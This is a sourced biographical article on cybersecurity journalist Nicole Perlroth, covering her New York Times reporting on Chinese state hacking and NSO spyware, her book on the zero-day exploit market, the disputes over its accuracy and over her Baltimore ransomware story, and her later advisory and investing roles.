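# Nicole Perlroth: cybersecurity reporter, author, adviser and investor

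## From Princeton and Forbes to The New York Times

Nicole Perlroth is an American journalist who covered hacking and digital espionage for The New York Times from 2011 to 2021. She wrote *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*, a prize-winning 2021 book on the trade in software flaws, and has since advised the US government and invested in security companies.

In cybersecurity, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that can let an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break into a system. State-sponsored hackers work for a government or under its direction. They do not always need a zero-day, and the break-in that established Perlroth's reputation as a reporter probably began with a deceptive email.

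### Education, early jobs and the hiring

Perlroth graduated from Princeton in 2004 with a degree in politics and Near Eastern studies. She traces that choice to the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Nicole Perlroth Talks Journalism, Cybersecurity, and Mission-Driven Work*, a profile in her old high school's newspaper, the M-Chronicle. She then worked without pay in Senator Edward Kennedy's foreign policy office, where she attended the congressional hearings on the attacks and typed up memos. A paid job might have followed if John Kerry had won the 2004 presidential election. Instead she worked as a paralegal and a consultant, and then in marketing at the fashion company Coach, which she disliked.

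Perlroth started in journalism with an evening class at New York University in 2007. The teacher, a New York Post columnist, suggested looking for expensive restaurants with health violations, and Perlroth searched city records until she found one in Chelsea with a terrible report. The owner said that the inspector had got drunk at the bar, passed out, and written the damning report to explain the lost hours, and that the restaurant had it on video, according to *Cyberwarfare Reporter Nicole Perlroth ’04 Traces Path to Government* (Wolff, 2022). The Post ran the story under the headline "It's Inspector 'Snooze'-eau". Perlroth has said that it set off a city-wide investigation, a claim that rests on her own recollection.

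Perlroth then earned a master's degree in journalism at Stanford. Most of her classmates wanted to cover politics or sport, but a business school course persuaded her that business reporting would be a quicker way into journalism. She joined Forbes, rose to deputy editor, and talked her editors into moving her from New York to the Bay Area to cover venture capital. She had no technical training when The Times called her about a job covering cybersecurity.

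Perlroth told a Stanford audience years later that the subject had struck her as "a little boring", according to *The New Cyber Arms Race in the Age of AI*, from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative. She went to the interviews intending to tell the editors they had the wrong candidate. Over two days she met more than ten reporters and editors and spent much of the time asking them about themselves. She asked a former food critic about exercise. At the end, the managing editor asked whether she considered herself a better writer or a better reporter, and she said writer. Her interviewers had decided she was a better reporter, because she had got personal details out of all of them, and The Times hired her the next day. Perlroth gives this as one reason she got the job. The other is that she could explain technical matters to readers with no technical background, which a general newspaper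 needed.

Sources disagree on when Perlroth moved to the Times. Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative dates the paper's approach to her to 2009 and Wolff dates it to 2010, while McGraw (2017), in *Show 138*, a podcast page from her years at the paper, has her joining the San Francisco bureau in 2011. Perlroth's reference to "the last year that I've been on this beat" in a January 2013 radio interview, KAWC's *'New York Times' Accuses China Of Being Behind Hacking* (2013), supports the later start. But the Stanford account has her starting just as Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage Iran's nuclear work, came to light, and researchers first found it in mid-2010. An approach in 2010 and a start in 2011 fits these accounts best.

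Veza's *Nicole Perlroth*, a biography on the security company's website, dates her departure from The Times to 2021. That makes ten years, which matches the "decade" in the French-American Foundation's *Nicole Perlroth*. The M-A Chronicle's figure of 11 years is right only if counted from the telephone call. A figure of 13 years also circulates, but it would put her start in 2008, before any source says The Times contacted her.

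### The hack of The Times in 2012

In October 2012 The Times was about to publish an investigation by David Barboza, its Shanghai bureau chief, which found that relatives of China's prime minister, Wen Jiabao, controlled investments worth at least $2.7 billion. Chinese officials warned that publication would have "consequences", and the paper asked AT&T, which monitored its computer network, to watch for unusual activity. The story went online on 25 October. According to Perlroth on PBS NewsHour, AT&T reported the same day that at least three of the paper's computers were communicating with servers it knew from attacks on other companies. AT&T believed the Chinese military was coordinating those attacks.

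The Times briefed the FBI, but the intruders stayed. They were especially active on 6 November, the night of the US presidential election, and some editors feared the intruders meant to shut down the paper's printing or its website. The next day, according to SecurityWeek's *New York Times Attacked By Chinese Hackers for Last 4 Months*, The Times hired Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins.

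Mandiant watched the hackers before removing them, to make sure that nobody was reaching confidential material and to learn enough about their methods to keep them out afterwards. The paper's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., later explained this in a memo to staff, which TheWrap's *N.Y. Times Attacked by Chinese Hackers* (2013) printed in full. Perlroth sat with the investigators while they watched. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *New York Times Hacked by China* (2013), thought that her presence gave the eventual story far more detail than such stories usually have.

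The team traced the intrusion back to 13 September, when Barboza was still finishing his reporting, according to The Next Web's *The New York Times faced a 4-month retaliation from Chinese hackers* (2013). Mandiant suspected that the hackers got in through a spear-phishing email, written to trick a particular employee into opening a harmful file or link, but it never found the email. The hackers then spent two weeks moving around the network until they reached the domain controller, the server that holds every employee's username and password. They copied the passwords, cracked them, and used them to enter other machines. They hid their location by routing their traffic through hijacked computers at universities in four US states and at a few small businesses and internet providers. They often started at 8 a.m. Beijing time and worked a normal day, and Perlroth was struck by how much this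 resembled an office job.

The hackers' actions showed that they wanted information about the Times's reporting. Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's chief security officer, said in CRN's *Forensic Investigators Track Times Attack Step By Step* that they could have entered hundreds of computers but entered only 53. They focused mostly on Barboza and Jim Yardley, a former Beijing bureau chief, and had brought custom tools for searching a reporter's email. They did not touch the presses. Bejtlich inferred that they had been ordered to find out what the two men were going to write, who their sources were, and whom they were talking to. The hackers were already inside six weeks before the article they were supposedly avenging appeared, so the timing also suggests spying rather than the "retaliation" that several outlets described at the time.

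The intruders were also looking for a confidential source who did not exist. Barboza had built the story from publicly available Chinese documents, and Perlroth said on PBS NewsHour that there was "no Deep Throat" to find. Jill Abramson, the paper's executive editor, said the intruders had not opened, downloaded or copied any emails or files from the Wen investigation.

Perlroth's article appeared online on 30 January 2013. The main figures, from the article and from Mandiant's comments on it, were these:

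| What | Figure |
|---|---|
| Length of the intrusion | About four months, from mid-September 2012 |
| Passwords taken | Those of every Times employee |
| Computers entered | 53 |
| Email accounts at the centre of the search | Two, Barboza's and Yardley's |
| Pieces of custom malware | 45, over three months |
| Pieces that the antivirus software caught | One |

Some coverage reported more than 50 hacked email accounts, apparently confusing the accounts with the 53 computers. In Threatpost's *Inside the Targeted Attack on The New York Times*, Bejtlich said that 45 pieces of malware was strikingly high for so few machines, since one or two would be usual. The antivirus figure embarrassed Symantec, whose products The Times used. Symantec replied that The Times had been using the wrong software for an attack of this kind, according to a separate article in The Next Web (2013).

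The evidence against China was circumstantial. The malware had turned up in hundreds of earlier attacks, and the traffic came through the same university computers that hackers had used against US military contractors. China's defence ministry called the accusation "unprofessional and baseless". The security analyst Jeffrey Carr made a more useful objection in Dark Reading, pointing out that anyone could download one of the remote-access tools in question and that China was Mandiant's "go-to culprit". Bejtlich partly conceded the point. He said that no single attack could be attributed to the Chinese military, and that the case came from watching one group steal data on Tibetan activists and then target an aerospace company. Those targets are a fair argument for a Chinese state interest, but weaker proof that soldiers carried out the attacks. The article was carefully worded on this point,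 attributing the link between the methods and the military to "some consultants".

Perlroth admitted on the radio that she was in an odd position, reporting on her own employer with the help of a firm it was paying. But the arrangement also made the story possible, because companies that had suffered such attacks kept quiet for fear that the news would hurt their share price. Perlroth has said that she had to persuade The Times to let her write about its own case. Within a day of publication, The Wall Street Journal and CNN International emerged as victims of similar attacks.

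### The army unit and the charges of 2014

In February 2013 Mandiant published a much larger accusation, tracing years of theft from American companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, which worked from buildings in Shanghai. Mandiant called this group APT 1 and identified three of its hackers. Perlroth wrote The Times's front-page account with David Sanger and Barboza. The group that had broken into the newspaper was a different, quieter one, which Mandiant called APT 12.

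Mandiant made the discovery. Visi Stark, the report's lead author, described its origins in an interview for Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be*. Stark's team had persuaded small firms to leave their hijacked servers running under observation, then watched terabytes of stolen documents pass through them. Mandiant's leaders at first refused to publish. They agreed after hearing a rumour that the government was about to expose the same servers, which would have ended the surveillance anyway. Stark wanted to embarrass the Chinese army and push Washington to act on what it already knew.

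Fifteen months later, on 19 May 2014, the Justice Department announced that a grand jury had indicted five members of Unit 61398, the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six American victims in nuclear power, metals and solar products, but does not include The Times.

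Perlroth's biographies give her part of the credit for the charges. According to the French-American Foundation, her "outing" of the army's hacking divisions "helped compel" them. DTEX's company biography, *Nicole Perlroth*, uses the same phrase. Veza omits "helped" and says her work "compelled" the charges.

The prosecutors' chronology does not support the stronger version. David Hickton, the US attorney in Pittsburgh who signed the indictment, gave his account in CyberWire's *10 years on* (2024). Soon after he took office in August 2010, the president of the steelworkers' union and the head of US Steel asked him to investigate the hacking of their industry. By October he had announced a dedicated cyber unit, which took up almost a fifth of the office. The unit was starting to develop evidence for the China case by September 2012, five months before the front-page account of Unit 61398 that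 Perlroth co-wrote.

Officials in Washington gave a similar account. John Carlin, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said in the Brookings Institution's *Tackling Emergency National Security Threats Through Law Enforcement* (2014) that the charges were "many years in the making". The department had trained a national network of prosecutors for such cases during 2012, and by December was publicly predicting that one of them would bring charges. According to The Washington Times (2014), Carlin also credited the FBI's own investigation with the evidence of who had done what on which day.

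In early 2013 China answered the reports about Unit 61398 by challenging the United States to produce evidence that would stand up in court. Carlin quoted that challenge in 2014 and said that the department had now met it. One of the five defendants, Wang Dong, was among the hackers whom Mandiant had identified. The publicity therefore helped shape how the government presented its case. But when the FBI's Robert Anderson announced the charges, he said that "Diplomatic efforts and public exposure have failed to curtail these activities," and so the government had taken the next step (Anderson 2014, *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*). The coverage did not compel the charges, but it is reasonable to say that it added to the pressure for them, provided that Mandiant and Perlroth's co-authors share the credit.

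### Spyware in Mexico

Perlroth's other much-cited investigation concerned NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software to governments. Its main product, Pegasus, can take over a phone and read what is on it. The Committee to Protect Journalists recounts that in 2016 researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group, caught someone using Pegasus with a set of zero-day exploits against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, whom they named the "million dollar dissident". In June 2017 Perlroth and Azam Ahmed, a Times correspondent in Mexico, reported that Mexican journalists, human rights lawyers and anti-corruption campaigners had received text messages designed to install Pegasus on their phones. NSO says it sells the software only for use against criminals and terrorists. As with the Chinese cases, outside specialists did the forensic work, this time Citizen Lab and several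 Mexican groups.

DTEX's biography also lists the blacklisting of NSO among the things that Perlroth's reporting "helped compel". The US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, in November 2021. The department said NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and others. The Times stories about Mexico had described that kind of abuse more than four years earlier. In the meantime, WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on its users, Citizen Lab documented many cases, and a consortium of news organisations published a large joint investigation of Pegasus in July 2021. The Times stories were one contribution among many, and the department credited no newspaper.

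The French-American Foundation also states that the Mexican investigation "was nominated for the Pulitzer Prize", and the M-A Chronicle repeats the claim. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a nominee as an entrant whom the jury has chosen as a finalist, and discourages people from calling themselves nominated "simply because an entry was sent to us". Work published in 2017 competed for the 2018 prizes. Fox Business' *2018 Pulitzer winners and finalists in journalism and arts* gives the full list, where The Times appears repeatedly, including for its coverage of Harvey Weinstein and of the Las Vegas shooting, but not for the spyware stories. In international reporting, the most likely category, Reuters won and the finalists were the Associated Press and BuzzFeed News. At most, then, The Times entered the stories, and even that rests on the biographies, since the Pulitzer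 office gives out no information on entrants.

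## The 2021 book on the cyberweapons market and its critics

Companies such as NSO need a steady supply of zero-days, and since 2013 Perlroth had been trying to find out where the zero-days come from. That year her editors put her on a small team reading the classified documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. She noticed hints that the NSA was buying zero-days from outside companies. Leon Panetta and Michael Hayden, both former directors of the CIA, told her that trying to investigate this trade fully was "a fool's errand", according to The New York Review of Books.

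Perlroth sold a book on the cyberweapons market in 2014. She told Janofsky, in *Every Attack Was Like a Slightly Deadlier Version Than the Last*, that she had expected to describe a theoretical danger, but unknown hackers leaked the NSA's tools while she was still writing. *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends: The Cyberweapons Arms Race* came out on 9 February 2021, after the pandemic had delayed it from the previous September. According to Haataja's law journal review, *Nicole Perlroth (2021) This is How They Tell Me the World Ends* (2022), the book draws on interviews with more than 300 people over seven years. It won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award for 2021 and, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books, a bronze medal in the Council on Foreign Relations' Arthur Ross Book Award.

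Perlroth modeled her book on Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys*, a bestseller about high-speed share trading, and chose one person to represent each part of the trade. For the government she used James Gosler, a retired NSA and CIA veteran whom several intelligence chiefs had described to her as the godfather of American cyberwar. For the brokers she used a man she gave the pseudonym Jimmy Sabien. This approach makes a secretive business easy to follow, but some claims about the whole trade rest on one participant's memory. Perlroth herself wrote that much of the trade "remains impenetrable".

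### How the market works

In the 1990s, hackers mostly looked for software flaws for fun or reputation. Microsoft was hurrying to catch up with its rival Netscape and often ignored their reports or had its lawyers send a stern letter. So the hackers posted the flaws on public mailing lists to shame the company into fixing them, as Perlroth recounted on the podcast Darknet Diaries. A single Microsoft exploit was worth almost nothing because there were so many. Exploits became more valuable after 2001, when destructive worms forced Microsoft to take security seriously and US agencies wanted more ways to spy on terrorists.

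A hacker who finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, which may pay a reward known as a bug bounty, or sell it to criminals on a black market. Brokers and governments usually pay much more than the makers, in a legal trade known in the business as the grey market. These buyers insist on secrecy, since an exploit loses most of its value once the maker learns of the flaw and fixes it.

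*Dirty Business*, an excerpt from the book, tells how Adriel Desautels became a broker by accident. In 2002 a stranger called and asked what he had to sell. Desautels had been working on an exploit that gave him control of any computer that played a particular music file, and he asked for $16,000 as a joke. The caller agreed at once. Desautels raised his price with each sale until buyers resisted, and was soon selling other hackers' work as well as his own. He sold only to American buyers and told himself that they were tracking terrorists and child predators.

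| Sale or offer | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Payment from iDefense, an early bug-buying firm | $100 |
| Desautels's first exploit, 2002 | $16,000 |
| An ordinary Windows flaw, sold through Sabien in the early 2000s | $50,000 |
| Desautels's later exploits | More than $90,000 |
| A remote break-in to an iPhone, around 2021 | $2.5 million |
| The same, from the broker Crowdfense | $3 million |

One of Perlroth's sources told her in 2013 that the whole market had passed $5 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The NSA budgeted about $25 million for buying such tools that year, and at $100,000 each, $5 billion would buy 50,000 exploits. The estimate may be wrong, and if it is right, it probably covers much more than zero-days.

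The NSA was a late customer because it already had enough skilled hackers. The early buyers were agencies that lacked them, including the CIA and, to Perlroth's surprise, the Missile Defense Agency. Some of the NSA's best hackers later left to found Vulnerability Research Labs, which could buy flaws from foreigners and turn them into reliable tools for the NSA. The founders no longer knew how the agencies used the tools they sold.

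Other governments then entered the market. Perlroth said in Fresh Air's *U.S. Cyber Weapons Were Leaked* that by 2021 the highest bidder for a way into an iPhone was a broker serving the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In Argentina she asked a man in the trade whether hackers there would sell only to "good Western governments". He laughed and told her that Argentines did not count the United States as one, and that sellers considered only how much cash a buyer offered. The Emirates also hired people. David Evenden, a former NSA employee, moved to Abu Dhabi in 2014 expecting to hunt terrorists, and quit after finding himself reading Michelle Obama's emails.

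### EternalBlue

Perlroth's main example of what can go wrong is EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA built for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It let an attacker's code spread automatically from one computer to the next. NSA insiders told her that it had produced some of their best counterintelligence, and that using it was like "fishing with dynamite". She writes that the agency kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years, while Haataja says it was seven.

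The government had a procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw or report it. The NSA had long asked whether "nobody but us" was skilled enough to exploit the flaw, and under George W. Bush this became a meeting where several agencies argued over what to do. Officials told Perlroth that they might keep a flaw in equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which few Americans used, but would lean towards telling Microsoft about one in Windows. The NSA kept EternalBlue even though it failed that test.

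In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, began to publish NSA tools. In 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software. The NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the exploit, and Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017. In May, North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. WannaCry hit British hospitals and companies around the world until a hacker found a mistake in its code and stopped it. A month later Russia used EternalBlue with other tools in an attack on Ukraine known as NotPetya, which shut down cash machines and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl, then spread to companies with connections to Ukraine. FedEx lost $400 million, Merck's vaccine production stopped, and the total damage was about $10 billion.

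EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when both attacks began, because a patch was already available. Defenders of the NSA can fairly say that the victims should have updated their computers, but many organisations take far longer than two months to do that. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given them years to update.

### The argument and the proposals

Perlroth argues that keeping flaws secret has become more dangerous because rival countries now use the same technology. In the Cold War the two sides used different machines, so an American spy who found a flaw in Soviet equipment could keep it secret without endangering anyone at home. Now both sides use Windows, iPhones and Siemens industrial controllers, so any flaw that a government keeps for spying also leaves its own hospitals and power stations open to attack. By paying for flaws, governments also give hackers a reason not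 to report them. Someone else can still find the same flaw or steal the exploit. EternalBlue is good evidence of the danger of theft, though it does not show how often rivals find the same flaw independently.

Perlroth holds the United States largely responsible for what followed. It was the first government to pay hackers for zero-days and for keeping quiet about them. Then, with Stuxnet, it and Israel showed every other government that code could wreck physical equipment. There were no agreed rules, she writes, so the United States made its own, "making it permissible to attack a country's critical infrastructure in peacetime". Iran built up its own hacking force soon afterwards and attacked 46 American banks and financial companies. Perlroth thinks the United States has the most to lose from this contest because it depends heavily on connected computers and neglects their defence. In The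 Christian Science Monitor's *Q&A with Nicole Perlroth*, she said that NSA staff working on offence outnumbered those on defence by 100 to 1.

The history in Perlroth's book complicates the question of blame. Gosler told her that the American programme began with Project Gunman, a 1984 search of equipment from the US embassy in Moscow. The search found tiny sensors hidden in typewriters, which the Soviets had used to record what embassy staff typed. On that evidence, the United States did much to create the market in zero-days, but it joined a spying contest in which it believed it was behind.

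Perlroth's proposals are more modest than the book's title suggests. She wants the government to hand unused zero-days to companies such as Microsoft and Apple much sooner, according to Willamette Week (2021). She also wants software makers to supply a "bill of materials", a list of each product's components, so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. She wants someone to identify and protect the free, volunteer-maintained code on which much commercial software depends. For everyone else, she recommends a different password for each account, two-factor authentication and prompt updates. When Janofsky mentioned reviewers who wanted more on solutions, she called the criticism "totally fair" and said that she had "jammed" the solutions into the epilogue.

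### The case for keeping some flaws secret

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, interviewed Perlroth on his show, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, a week after the book's publication. Baker (2021) called the interview "occasionally confrontational" and listed American responsibility for the cyber arms race among its topics.

Much of the case for secrecy comes from officials whom Perlroth interviewed. Flaws give intelligence agencies information they could not easily get otherwise, as EternalBlue did. Restraint by one country would not end the trade, since other governments now pay as much or more. US officials also objected to treaties, telling Perlroth that the military command behind American attacks would have to obey one, while China, Russia and Iran give such work to contractors and criminals who might ignore it. These are good reasons for keeping some flaws secret, but they do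 little to justify concealing a serious flaw in Windows for five years.

The New York Review of Books sided with Perlroth. Its reviewer thought the real fool's errand was building up an arsenal in the belief that it would keep the country safe. Lee (2023), a former senior CIA official, called the book "a harsh critique of the Intelligence Community" in *Review Essay*, published in the CIA's journal. Lee did not try to rebut the book and recommended it to intelligence officers as an introduction to the subject.

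Haataja was more sceptical about the size of the threat. Perlroth warns of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", but Haataja pointed out that most of the attacks in the book did limited technical damage, and that physical destruction is extremely rare. Haataja added that Perlroth largely ignores the progress states have made since 2013 in agreeing how international law applies to hacking. Perlroth meant to alarm people, and said on Fresh Air that she would rather readers "be scared" and protect themselves than wait for a catastrophe.

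In Errata Security's *Perlroth's book on the cyberarms market* (2021), Rob Graham, who runs a small security company, attacked the book's emphasis on zero-days. He wrote that hackers rarely use them and that other methods usually work better. Perlroth partly concedes this, since her book, according to Publishers Weekly's reviewer, includes the figure that 98% of attacks involve neither zero-days nor malicious software. Her case therefore has to rest on a few very damaging attacks, and even WannaCry and NotPetya used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

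### Errors and exaggeration

Some technical readers objected more to the book's details than to its argument. A reader who enjoyed and recommended the book published one of the most careful lists of objections on jericho.blog (2021). Early in the book, Perlroth says that Stuxnet used seven zero-day exploits, when the accepted number is four. Lee took the figure of four Windows zero-days from a later chapter, so the book appears to be inconsistent. Perlroth also says that DoublePulsar, another leaked NSA tool, installed EternalBlue, when attackers used EternalBlue to install DoublePulsar. She also writes that some people wanted a hacker "stripped" of his "cybersecurity license", but no such license exists.

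The same reader was baffled that Perlroth threw away her spare laptop in Buenos Aires. During a hacking conference there, she had returned to her hotel room to find the door and the safe open and the laptop moved. The reader pointed out that an expert might have found rare spying software on the laptop and perhaps learned who had put it there.

Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, was much harsher and called the book "borderline unreadable". Eden checked a quotation in which Panetta warns that hackers could derail "passenger trains loaded with lethal chemicals". In the recording, Panetta says only "trains". Eden also disliked the stock descriptions of hackers as ponytailed or pimply basement dwellers. A second post on jericho.blog (2021) also criticized these descriptions and collected more than a dozen examples of exploits described as bombs, missiles and land mines.

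Perlroth told Wolff that she had "fact-checked this book to death" but knew that some of her technical descriptions would "drive people crazy". She said that these critics were few and that she had not written the book for them. She told Janofsky that she wrote for readers like her mother, and that some of those who called the book wrong were people whose work for unsavoury governments she had exposed. Writing for lay readers is a good answer to complaints about simplification, which Eden expressly did not make. It does not excuse a wrong number or a licence that does not exist, which those readers are least able to notice. But none of these slips undermines her account of who buys zero-days or of what happened to EternalBlue.

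### The Baltimore story

A more serious dispute concerns an article that Perlroth wrote for The Times with Scott Shane, a colleague who covered national security. On 7 May 2019 Baltimore's officials discovered that ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, had disabled many of the city's computers. The attackers used a type called RobbinHood and demanded 13 bitcoin, then worth about $100,000, which the city refused to pay. Officials put the cost at more than $18 million, according to UPI (2019).

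On 25 May Perlroth and Shane reported that EternalBlue had been a "key component" of the attack, citing unnamed security experts who had been briefed on it. Baltimore's city council president used the report to ask for federal disaster aid. Other specialists immediately doubted the story. In *Baltimore's Ransomware Mess Is Its Own Fault*, Hackett (2019) quoted Dave Aitel, a former NSA hacker, who said that neither public facts nor his own sources supported it. Hackett added that if the story was true, Baltimore had failed for two years to install Microsoft's patch.

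The NSA's denials came mostly through other people. Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the agency, said on 30 May that no "indefensible" government tool was spreading ransomware, according to CyberScoop. His point was that administrators could have blocked EternalBlue by updating their systems, which is not a denial that anyone used it in Baltimore. The next day Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, said NSA leaders had told him there was "no evidence at this time" that EternalBlue had played a role in getting into the network or moving through it. CyberScoop's *Sen. Van Hollen* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen went further after a briefing on 3 June, saying the federal agencies investigating the attack had concluded that EternalBlue was not involved. The NSA had an obvious interest in that answer, and it was unclear whether its briefings relied on its own knowledge or on the FBI's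 investigation.

Joe Stewart, a malware analyst working with the security firm Armor, independently examined a sample of the ransomware and found no EternalBlue code in it, nor any other means of spreading by itself, according to Krebs on Security (2019). The attackers could still have used EternalBlue separately to reach more computers, but Stewart thought it unlikely. Such attackers usually take control of a network's most important machines quietly and then lock everything at once, and by 2019 security software would probably have detected EternalBlue.

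The Times stood by its reporting. According to Technical.ly, its reporters said in a follow-up article that all four contractors helping the city recover had told them EternalBlue was present. They added that investigators had found a web shell, a program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. Accounts from four firms with access to the network would be good evidence that someone had used EternalBlue there, but they would not show that the people who locked the files had used it.

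Perlroth later gave up the central claim while defending the article's larger point. In a book passage that Graham quotes, she complains that critics dwelt on "the technical detail" that the ransomware "had not spread with EternalBlue" and ignored the damage the exploit had done in other American towns. Graham said she was refusing to correct a falsehood on the grounds that the rest of the story was true. The criticism is fair, because the exploit's part in the attack was the article's main news and the council president had acted on it. Another line in the book, apparently also about Baltimore, describes one attacker using ransomware and another using EternalBlue to steal data. That account would reconcile Stewart's analysis with what the contractors told The Times, though not with the federal agencies' conclusion.

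In May 2025 an Iranian man, Sina Gholinejad, pleaded guilty to taking part in the RobbinHood attacks, including the one on Baltimore, according to The Record's *Iranian pleads guilty to launching Baltimore ransomware attack*. Prosecutors said the group broke into its victims' networks through administrators' accounts or software vulnerabilities, SC Media's *Guilt admitted by RobbinHood ransomware attacker* reports. That description covers many victims over five years and does not establish whether anyone used EternalBlue in Baltimore.

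## Government adviser, investor and podcast host

Perlroth left The Times in 2021, the year her book came out. She believed she had done all a reporter could to make people aware of the problem, and told Wolff the following spring, "I think I could have more impact behind the scenes." She later gave the M-A Chronicle a more personal reason, saying that after thinking about a problem for so long "you start wanting more", and that it would have felt "really weird" to refuse if somebody asked her to help solve it.

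Kiersten Todt, another Princeton graduate, asked whether Perlroth would help the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) step up its work. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks, and Todt was chief of staff to its director, Jen Easterly.

### The CISA committee

In December 2021 Easterly appointed Perlroth and 22 other people to a new Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. Its members included people from Apple, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business (CISA, 2021). Nextgov's *Hacker, Journalist Among CISA Directors’ 23 New Cybersecurity Advisors* (2021) described Perlroth and Jeff Moss, a prominent hacker, as exceptions on an industry-dominated committee.

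CISA's *Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Charter* (2023) describes the committee's duties as "solely advisory". Members served two-year terms without pay, and the director could remove any of them at will. They could not speak for the agency or, as committee members, lobby Congress about particular laws. But CISA's *Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Bylaws* (2023) required the director to answer the committee's recommendations in writing within 90 days, with a plan for carrying out those she accepted and a justification for rejecting the others. In this respect Perlroth gained something by moving from newspaper reporting, since a reporter cannot demand such a response from an official.

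Wolff reported in May 2022 that Perlroth planned to help set up a programme that would bring private-sector security experts into government for a time. In June, CISA (2022) announced its Cyber Innovation Fellows. Specialists would join the agency's technical teams for a few days a month, for up to four months, while their usual employers kept paying them. The first group would have at most eight people. The scheme's close resemblance to Perlroth's plan is weak evidence that she helped create it, and the agency announced it two weeks before the committee voted on its first recommendations about staffing.

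According to CISA's *Subcommittee Factsheet* (2022), Perlroth had joined two of the committee's working groups, one on the shortage of skilled staff and the other on the agency's public communications. Both presented proposals in Austin on 22 June 2022, at a meeting she attended six months after joining the committee. The committee approved the proposals unanimously, according to the minutes (CISA, 2022). The workforce group wanted CISA to make provisional job offers within 90 days, open a training academy with colleges and companies, and create a cyber version of the Peace Corps. The communications group wanted the agency to hold regular briefings for cybersecurity reporters, who were Perlroth's former colleagues, and to line up outside supporters before it released news.

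She also told the M-A Chronicle that she had helped put American companies on alert for possible retaliation by hackers. The M-A Chronicle reported that she coordinated responses between government and business as well. This probably refers to the months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when CISA urged companies to prepare for attacks in a campaign called Shields Up. The committee had no operational role, so any such help must have been informal.

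Perlroth's biographies differ on whether she still advises CISA. In June 2024 Ballistic Ventures (2024), a venture capital firm that was promoting her, announced that she "actively serves" on CISA's advisory committee. This was correct, as CISA (2024) listed her as a member the following month. CISA (2025) does not list her among those who attended the meeting of 11 October 2024, but six other members are also missing from the list.

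On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). The order also removed the boards that investigated major hacks and advised on AI safety, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), and was not a judgement on Perlroth or her committee. In a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and attached a list of affected bodies that includes the CISA committee.

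Perlroth served from December 2021 until 20 January 2025 at the latest. The mass dismissal most likely ended her service, although she could have left quietly in the preceding months. The timing of the dismissal also weakened the committee's final recommendations, which it had approved in October, because the 90 days for answering them ran out in January. By August 2025 the committee's web page at CISA listed no members and still showed the May 2023 charter, which was due to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it.

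### The Council on Foreign Relations task force

Perlroth also joined a task force on cyberspace at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private think tank in New York. *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (Fick, Miscik and colleagues, 2022) sets out the task force's proposals, which the government was free to ignore. Veza's biography overstates this work when it credits her with having "helped draft a new U.S. cyber foreign policy".

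The report says that "the era of the global internet is over", because the single open network that American policy had promoted for thirty years has fragmented. It recommends that the United States gather its allies around a shared, trusted version of the internet and get its own defences in order. It also recommends more precise diplomatic and economic pressure on adversaries and more disruptive hacking operations against them, while stating openly which kinds of target the United States will leave alone, according to the extract in The Living Library's *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*.

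The second recommendation fits Perlroth's book only in part. A public promise to spare certain targets would address her complaint that the United States had made attacks on critical infrastructure permissible in peacetime. More American hacking is harder to reconcile with her argument that other countries had learned to hack from the American example. But these reports are written to reach consensus among people who disagree, so the text is a poor guide to what any one member thought.

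### Silver Buckshot and Ballistic

In May 2022 Perlroth was "starting to think about" working with security start-ups, according to Wolff. She soon had her own fund and an advisory role at a much larger firm.

The fund, Silver Buckshot Ventures, is named for the idea that no single "silver bullet" product will stop hackers, but many small ones together might. In Founder Real Talk's *Nicole Perlroth, Cybersecurity Advisor and Author, on Modern-Day Cybersecurity* (2023), she described it as a "mission fund" for start-ups that would between them "take out every tool in an attacker's arsenal". She was still building it in May 2023, although *Silver Buckshot Ventures*, on the investor database Fundable, dates its founding to 2022. Its size is unclear, but Fundable lists three investments and no rounds that the fund led, which suggests a small fund that invests alongside bigger ones.

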